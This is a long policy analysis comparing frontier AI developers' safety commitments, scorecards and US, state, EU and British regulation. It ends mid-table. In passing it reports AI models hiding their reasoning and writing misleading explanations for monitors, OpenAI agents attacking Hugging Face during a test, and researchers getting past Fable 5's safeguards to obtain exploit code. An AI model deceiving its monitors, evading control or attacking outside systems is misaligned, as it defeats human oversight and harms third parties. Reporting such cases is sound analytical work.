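Google's AI division, now called Google DeepMind, is an unusually useful comparison because DeepMind's founders had many of the same worries as the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic but did not get the structure they wanted.

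### What happened to the promises about weapons

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract and published a set of principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. That autumn it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles and partly because it lacked some of the security certifications. Google therefore gave up revenue to keep a public commitment, at least for a time, even though no trust or foundation controlled it.

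Google removed the pledge on 4 February 2025, more than six and a half years after making it. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of DeepMind and head of Google DeepMind, explained the new principles in a post with James Manyika, another senior executive. They cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. Google now promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, which leaves far more room for military work.

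OpenAI removed its explicit ban on military uses in January 2024, a year before Google. The Future of Life Institute finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans between 2024 and 2026. Having a trust or foundation in control did not prevent the reversals or obviously delay them.

In early 2026, the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic refused because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the Defense Department also labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement allowed broad military use.

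Anthropic's refusal is some of the best evidence that a developer will accept a serious loss on principle. It is weak evidence for mission bodies, because OpenAI also has one and took the work. Anthropic's limits also allow a good deal. Journalists asked Dario Amodei whether the company's AI had played a role in an American air strike in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. He did not know how the military had used the system, but he said any such use would not have crossed the company's red lines, because a human made the final decision.

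### Scores for the White House commitments

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two of the researchers independently scored every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and the whole team settled disagreements.

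OpenAI met 25 of the 30 criteria, Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Meta 20. The average was 16. xAI never signed. The differences at the top are too small to mean much, because only one point separates Anthropic from Google and the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their judgements, roughly seven per company. Microsoft, which also has no mission body, met 22.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models. But they did not meet the criterion for empowering trust and safety teams. Google was one of two companies that did, partly because it had made those teams' assessments part of its process for launching models.

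These scores measure disclosure, so a company that did everything it promised but published nothing would have scored zero. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta, got no points for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that fully describing this security could weaken it, so a low score may sometimes reflect sensible secrecy. A company can also document a safety process in detail and then override it when a deadline approaches.

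### The Seoul commitments and the retreat from pausing

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, all five developers promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

xAI published only a draft by the deadline, missed its own date for the final version and finished it in August 2025. Google had a framework but released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 about three weeks before publishing a safety report on it, explaining that the release was experimental. Sixty British lawmakers later accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. OpenAI was not consistently better, since it released GPT-4.1 that April with no safety report because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier.

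Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray, Simeon Campos and Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI graded 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can be catastrophic. They reported in 2025 that the frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. In SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, Anthropic scored 35% and OpenAI 33%, compared with 22% for Meta, 20% for Google DeepMind and 18% for xAI.

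This gap is much clearer than the one for the White House commitments, and it favours the companies with mission bodies. But a framework is a written plan, and companies have since retreated from what they wrote. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 comparison of safety frameworks, expert reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause in extreme cases. One reviewer wrote that Google DeepMind had effectively cancelled the pause commitments in its earlier framework, and that OpenAI had left itself room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Another thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined everyone's frameworks.

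Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system of safety pledges that began to erode before governments had built a durable replacement. Competition seems to explain the retreat better than corporate structure does, since four companies with very different owners all pulled back.

The frameworks also differ in who can stop a model. According to the reviewers, OpenAI's management can override its internal Safety Advisory Group, Google DeepMind has no clear decision-maker for frontier safety concerns, Meta's framework gives its board no power over deployment, and xAI's framework names nobody with authority to decide. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can still halt a release if management overrides the advisory group, but the other three companies have no equivalent.

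### How the AI Safety Index works

The *AI Safety Index* is the broadest comparison. For the July 2026 edition, staff at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. They used company documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey, and sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven academics and governance experts then graded each company from A+ to F in the areas they knew best, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades in each area, then averaged the six areas.

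| Developer | Mission body | White House criteria met, of 30 (Wang and colleagues) | Framework score (SaferAI, July 2025) | Overall score, where 4.0 is an A (Future of Life Institute, July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 24 | 35% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 25 | 33% | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | No | 23 | 20% | 2.01 |
| Meta | No | 20 | 22% | 1.32 |
| xAI | No | Did not sign | 18% | 0.65 |

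The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and often cannot distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little. Some indicators directly reward cooperation, such as whether a company answered the institute's own survey, which xAI failed to do this time. Another is whether the company endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. The panel is not entirely detached either, since one of its seven experts, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, the advocacy group whose staff helped to write the critical audit of OpenAI.

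OpenAI's result for risk assessment shows that a developer can score well and still act unsafely. The company ranked first because it tested for a wide range of dangers and worked with many outside testers. About five weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The reviewers had noticed a related weakness, that OpenAI had completed outside testing only after broad use inside the company. But the attack resulted from how OpenAI ran a test, and the reviewers' grade mostly reflected how much testing it did.

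A narrower comparison ranked the developers differently. According to ZURB, a design company that publishes a technology newsletter, Guidelight AI Standards graded five developers on their published plans for containing an escaped AI. OpenAI came first with 3 out of 5, mainly because it had paused work and described the steps it took. Anthropic and Meta came last. Here too, a developer may have an innocent reason for publishing few details, because a company that breaks a very specific public promise may face a claim of deceptive marketing.

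### What the ranking can support

OpenAI and Anthropic take the top two places in all three columns of the table, but this is weaker evidence that structure matters than it appears. If structure had no effect and the five companies finished in random order, those two would still take the top two places, in either order, one time in ten on any one scorecard. The three scorecards also rely on many of the same documents, and the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators for its section on frameworks, so they are not three separate confirmations.

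The index is also a slightly circular test of mission bodies, because one of its governance indicators is whether a company's legal structure puts safety before profit. Without the governance area, the other five published letter grades average about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI, 2.0 for Google DeepMind, 1.0 for Meta and 0.5 for xAI. The order stays the same, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind are almost tied.

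Scores differ much more among companies with no controlling trust or foundation than between OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In the official scores, Google DeepMind is 0.27 behind OpenAI and 1.36 ahead of xAI. The people at the two companies are a likely explanation for Google DeepMind's lead over xAI. DeepMind's founders worried about AGI from the start and hired researchers who shared that concern, while the reviewers found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team.

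The same explanation could account for much of Anthropic's lead. Its founders cared enough about safety to create the trust, and would probably have published detailed safety policies without it. To separate the effect of structure from the effect of beliefs, we would need to compare companies with similar founders but different structures, and Google DeepMind comes closest to allowing that. It does somewhat worse than OpenAI and Anthropic on most measures, but the institute gave its whistleblowing policy 5.6 out of 10, between Anthropic's 5.7 and OpenAI's 5.4. Google has not published that policy in full and described much of it only in its survey response.

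A developer's score can also change quickly while control of the company stays the same. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI ranked fourth and Meta sixth in the December 2025 index. By July, xAI had fallen to seventh, and Meta had risen to fourth after publishing a fuller framework, with no change in Zuckerberg's control.

Founder control further complicates the comparison because it can lengthen a company's horizon even without a trust or foundation. Google also has Alphabet's profits, about $100 billion net in 2024, so it can finance AI research without asking investors to accept a new legal structure, as OpenAI had to. This makes it harder to excuse Google's broken promises as necessary for survival. Developers with and without a controlling trust or foundation are also becoming more alike. Lichtenberg notes that the share structure Anthropic adopted for its listing borrows ideas from Zuckerberg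 and Musk.

The scorecards show that developers with mission bodies tend to publish more about their safety work and plan it in more detail, but there is little sign that the mission bodies are the cause. There is even less evidence that these companies would stop when stopping was expensive. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the index's panel, said in the Future of Life Institute's summary that companies are now planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

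### Staff doubts at Anthropic and OpenAI

Employees may know things that scorecards don't measure. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from November, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest unreleased models can be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to control, and the most advanced ones had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can solve these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

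Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks are, and staff with direct knowledge of the models feared that leaders would choose profit over safety. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic made a similar point in September. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He thought companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. In the earlier model, this fear of rivals shortened a mission-driven developer's horizon.

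The sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. The report also does not show that Anthropic and OpenAI are more dangerous than Google, Meta or xAI, because Mills did not investigate the last three in the same way. Anthropic and OpenAI have recruited people who worry about AI and are therefore more likely to notice a danger and talk about it, which may be an advantage. Google's staff won a pledge on weapons in 2018 without a trust or foundation to help them, but the pledge did not last.

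OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic replied that it may hold back "even when it costs us". Staff have also debated keeping the most powerful models for internal use only. Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out that this would not make the models safe. The attack on Hugging Face supports this, since it came mainly from a model that OpenAI never planned to release.

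## United States federal policy on frontier AI since 2023

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all American companies, so the US federal government has more legal power over them than any other elected government. Its policy on frontier AI has changed direction twice since 2023, once because a different party won the presidency and once because AI models had become much better at hacking.

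### The 2023 order and its revocation

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). Developers who trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations had to report it to the government, including its safety test results and how they protected it from theft. No publicly known model had used that much computing power, so the requirement was meant for future systems.

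Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI let the government learn about dangerous models but gave it no power to stop them. The order relied on the Defense Production Act for its reporting requirements, and the next president could revoke it without Congress. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring developers to report regularly, but had not finalized it when Biden left office.

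Donald Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as he had promised during his campaign. It had lasted 448 days. Three days after the repeal, he issued a new order (Federal Register, 2025) telling his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under the repealed one and to write an action plan.

The revocation followed an election rather than new evidence about AI, but electoral short-termism describes it poorly. Trump argued that the order hindered innovation, which can be a sincere concern about the long run. In the earlier model, the problem is less impatience than *h*, the chance of losing power, because a president who expects a successor to cancel a precaution has less reason to take it.

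### A safety institute without "safety" in its name

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency that develops technical standards. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to their major new models before and after release.

On 3 June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He kept its voluntary testing of American models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He also told it to assess foreign AI systems and to oppose foreign rules that he considered burdensome.

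The administration published its action plan seven weeks later. Most of its 90 or so measures were meant to speed up AI development, for instance by making data centres easier to build. But the plan did more to address AI's risks than the speeches of 2025 suggested it would. It called for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and for research on how to understand and control AI systems.

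### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the department later wanted to use Anthropic's AI model Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic kept its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

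In February 2026, after months of talks, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly accused Anthropic of endangering national security. The department formally designated the company a supply chain risk in March. Hegseth made the designation under two different laws, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Trump also banned Anthropic throughout the government, and Hegseth ordered military contractors not to do any business with it. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars.

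The government had a serious argument, because a military that plans around a supplier's software needs to know that it will work in an emergency. Hegseth argued that Anthropic's restrictions could make a model shut down during an operation. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who thought the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national security work. Anthropic replied that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

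Courts have split on the case. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of the two designations and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, adds that Lin did not consider the company's products a meaningful threat to national security. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, and rejected the retaliation claim.

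Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) thought in November that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

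Worrying about dependence on a supplier involves looking ahead, but it explains only part of what the government did. If the department feared that Claude would fail at a bad moment, it could have switched suppliers without stopping contractors from using Claude for unrelated civilian work. In late June, while the designation was still in force, the Commerce Department let selected companies and federal agencies use Anthropic's best hacking model to defend critical infrastructure. That decision is hard to reconcile with a fear that Anthropic would sabotage its own products.

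The dispute was mostly about who decides how the military uses AI. It doesn't look like electoral short-termism either, since few people base their vote on the terms of a software contract. The department had a democratic argument, because elected lawmakers decide what is lawful and nobody elected Anthropic. But lawmakers wrote most of the relevant laws before AI could search through everyone's data at once, so "all lawful purposes" may allow uses they never considered.

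Anthropic went to court and overturned part of the government's action in under six months, but a member of the public who thinks Anthropic drew its limits in the wrong place has no similar remedy.

### Mythos and the order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it only to selected partners. On 2 June, Trump signed an order called *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

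Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* notes that the administration had earlier considered a 90-day period.

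All of this is voluntary, and a clause in the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* quotes a White House post saying the government was not overseeing AI models, because oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

The administration quickly changed its mind because of new evidence. Midterm elections were five months away, so public worry about AI may have contributed, but Mythos is enough to explain the change. Still, Trump was responding to a danger that had already appeared, which took less foresight than setting Biden's threshold.

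The order is also narrow. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift from safety, such as aligning AI with human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. Because the NSA's threshold depends on hacking ability, a model that deceived its developers but hacked poorly would not be covered. The paper adds that 30 days may be too short to find the risks, and that developers can decline to take part.

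### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was the public version, and Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, offered to selected partners.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models |
| 12 June | Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use them. Anthropic could not check nationality quickly enough, so it switched them off for everyone |
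| 14 June | More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions |
| 26 June | The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5. OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request |
| 30 June | The government lifted the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 |

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, as Reuters reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw.

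Anthropic thought this was far too little to justify a recall. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), it said that every model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. It also said CAISI's researchers agreed its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had an obvious interest in these conclusions, but the outside experts who wrote to Lutnick supported its position. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

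A precaution does not require proof of harm, however. The government stopped a very popular product three days after its release because officials feared what hostile states might do with it. If Anthropic itself had withdrawn the model for that reason, that would be good evidence of a long horizon. The government also acted faster than OpenAI did that summer, when weeks passed between the first warning about its agents and the end of the tests.

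The way the government acted is harder to defend. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern. The legal basis was also doubtful. The Commerce Department had advised companies since 2009 that using software remotely does not count as exporting it, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

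Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it was based on the government's own assessment of the risks, and named CAISI as the body responsible for such assessments. He conceded that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter, but said the law did not require this. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials were making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

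The Trump administration could have had clearer rules ready. Biden's officials had issued a rule in January 2025 to control exports of model weights, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. Seventeen months later, it went further than that rule by restricting access to the model itself. It had to improvise, as OpenAI did with its safeguards for models with critical capabilities.

Some critics saw the episode as political. *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), from the libertarian R Street Institute, quotes Adam Thierer as saying that the administration's priorities had apparently shifted to "taking down Anthropic". The Pentagon dispute makes this plausible, but two weeks later the government also restricted OpenAI, with which it was on better terms. It made a request to OpenAI but threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties, perhaps partly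 because Anthropic had already refused a request. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted calls to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

Officials most likely took a hurried precaution against a near-term danger, and their bad relationship with Anthropic probably made them less patient. There is little sign that they were planning for the long term or thinking about the next election.

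The reversal also had mixed causes. Officials had new evidence, because Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. But Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models, computing power for testing and staff for joint research. It was preparing to list its shares, which gave it good reason to settle. Lutnick said the two weeks had gone into ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, a very vague description.

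### A licensing system in practice

After June, developers had to consider what might happen if they refused a voluntary request. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they do not follow the order's procedure. Axios reported that the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which republishes a CNBC report, says officials had begun deciding which companies got early access to the latest models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

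In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that none of these steps amounts to licensing on its own, but together they let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public can have it. Conner accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects that Congress never authorised such a system and that the public cannot see its rules.

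People with quite different politics reached the same conclusion. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the June order as an involuntary system of prior approval. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some in the technology industry, which had counted heavily on Trump's hands-off approach, even wanted Biden-style regulation back. Biden's order had placed much lighter demands on developers than Trump's administration was now making.

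The administration finished its testing framework in early August but did not publish it. In a second analysis, *The Many Open Questions*, published in October by the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) pointed out that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it or whether developers could share models with other governments. The last question matters in practice because Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

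Publishing the hacking tests could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass, so there is good reason to keep the tests secret. That reason does not apply to deadlines, grounds for refusal or a way to appeal. Conner imagines an administration that gives its own party early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other party. He has no evidence that this has happened, but it would be hard to detect under a secret framework.

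The secrecy also makes mistakes harder to reverse. Anthropic could have challenged Lutnick's letter in court, as its customer did, but a company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge, and the public may never learn what officials asked for. Within a week of the June order, the law professor Heath had warned in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) that it relied on broad executive discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

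### How long federal commitments lasted

The lifetime of the 2023 reporting duty falls in the middle of the range for the companies' promises.

| Commitment | Made | Dropped | Lasted | Who dropped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons | June 2018 | February 2025 | 6 years 8 months | Google |
| OpenAI's cap on investors' returns | March 2019 | October 2025 | 6 years 7 months | OpenAI, with two attorneys general's consent |
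| Anthropic's pledge to pause | September 2023 | February 2026 | 2 years 5 months | Anthropic |
| Federal duty to report large training runs | October 2023 | January 2025 | 15 months | A newly elected president |
| xAI's status as a benefit corporation | April 2023 | May 2024 | 13 months | xAI |
| OpenAI's superalignment team, which was to get 20% of its computing power | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months | OpenAI |

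These are a handful of well-known cases, so the averages mean little and the reasons for the changes are more informative. Competition or the need for money led to most of the companies' reversals, which could come at any time. The federal duty ended because of an election, on a date everyone knew in advance, and voters could hear the promise to repeal it before they voted. That made the reversal more legitimate, but a precaution that could be repealed every four years is still weak protection against a danger that takes ten years to develop.

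Trump's assurance that there would be no mandatory licensing is harder to place in such a table, because developers could rely on it in practice for only ten days, even though the clause is still in force. The clause limits only one section of the order, so Lutnick did not technically breach it by using a different law.

Parts of federal AI policy survived the change of president. The federal institute has existed for three years under two names, and when Anthropic's models returned, the company described nearly two years of cooperation with the government on testing before release. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in Trump's order resemble tasks in Biden's. Both presidents relied mainly on voluntary cooperation and on powers that agencies already had. The most durable federal policy has therefore been voluntary testing, though the original agreements did not cover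 every frontier developer or require anyone to publish the results.

### Three proposals in Congress

Neither president asked Congress to put a system of frontier AI testing into law before starting one. A law would be harder to cancel than an executive order, because a new president would need majorities in both chambers to repeal it. (Trump did want Congress to act on a different question. His order of December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), was part of an effort to override state AI laws.)

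By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Sponsor or status | What sets it apart |
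|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

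The SAFE AI Act would do the most to solve the problems that the developers' own arrangements have not solved. It would give government evaluators a legal right to work inside AI developers, which the evaluators now inside OpenAI and Anthropic lack. A limit on the growth of capabilities would bind every American developer at once, though not foreign ones.

A power to block models could also be abused, and June 2026 suggests that the procedure for using it matters a good deal. Conner wants any restriction on a model to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule it. Anthropic made a similar request on the day it lost Fable 5, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

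All three proposals are short of time, because any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if the next Congress passed it in its first month, they would begin in mid-2028, a few months before the next presidential election.

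## State, European and British rules, and what developers asked of lawmakers

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI safety, so most federal rules depend on presidential orders that the next president can cancel. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws, which are harder to undo. Britain has not, but its government testing institute has operated since 2023 under governments of both major parties.

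### California's vetoed bill and its replacement

California's first attempt, SB 1047, passed the state legislature in August 2024. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to have a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down and, from January 2026, undergo a yearly audit by an outside firm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. According to CIO Dive, one of his concerns was that it failed to address smaller developers.

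Exactly a year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that train models with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must write and follow a safety framework, according to an analysis for the California Legislature (2025). They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. It also requires companies to summarize for the state the catastrophic risks they find in models used only internally, such as the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

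SB 53 sets almost no safety standards of its own, but it makes each company's framework enforceable:

1. The developer chooses its own danger thresholds and precautions, and publishes them.
2. As long as the framework stands, breaking it also breaks the law. Morrison Foerster (2025), a law firm, notes that the state's attorney general enforces the penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.
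3. The developer may change the framework, but has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

If Anthropic's old pledge to pause had been in an SB 53 framework, the state could have sued the company for continuing to train without the promised precautions. But Anthropic could still have dropped the pledge, as it did in February 2026, because the law lets developers withdraw a promise openly, and Anthropic announced and explained the change.

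Vague wording also protects a developer that writes its own rules, because it has an advantage in arguing about what they mean. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, saying the company had rated GPT-5.3-Codex a high cybersecurity risk and then released it without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods.

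Lawmakers weakened SB 53 before they passed it. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), one version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not. Another version would have had developers disclose whether they could shut down a model, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to be able to, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. A state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. The law will remain in force after Governor Newsom, who signed it, leaves office in January 2027.

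### New York and Illinois

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and two large states have since passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but it requires them to report critical incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

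The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much stronger. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's before she signed it that December.

Illinois went further than either by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Its law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require these audits. SB 1047 would have required audits from January 2026, six months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. An auditor might not have prevented the attack, but would probably have examined OpenAI's monitoring.

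### Europe's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives officials much more power. Since August 2025, any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has had to document it, summarise its training data and have a copyright policy. The strictest duties apply to models that could pose "systemic" risks, which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

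The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself and tell a developer to restrict or withdraw one. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent is about 11 days of a company's revenue, while California's maximum fine for one violation is 13 minutes of OpenAI's revenue.

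European governments have come under pressure to slow AI regulation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 until as late as December 2027, and later for AI built into products. The proposal did not delay the main duties for general-purpose models, although developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

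### Britain's AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Labour, which won the 2024 election, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and still runs it under the current prime minister, Andy Burnham. The institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and helped test the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5.

It has no legal power to demand a model or block its release, so it depends on developers' cooperation. Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but it has not passed any. On 30 November 2026 Burnham called for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he wants international principles to come before a British bill.

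The American federal institute has survived in much the same way, with a new name and no power to compel testing. Perhaps voluntary testing lasts because it places little burden on developers and nobody has a strong reason to abolish it.

| Rules | Start | What officials can compel | What lawmakers removed or delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers publish and follow their own frameworks, and report incidents | Outside audits |
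| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Similar duties, with faster incident reports | A ban on unreasonably risky releases, and much larger fines |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Independent audits as well | Audits start only in 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025 | Testing and risk reduction, and withdrawal of a model if necessary | Enforcement began a year after the duties |
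| UK AI Security Institute | November 2023 | Nothing | A promised law has not arrived |

### What developers said about these laws

A company that plans for the long term should want good rules early, because laws take years to pass and come into force. California's SB 1047 is probably the best test of whether developers do, because in August 2024 it was close to becoming law and a developer's opinion could have affected the outcome. A company risks little by supporting a bill that is unlikely to pass.

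| Developer | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Federal override of state laws | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
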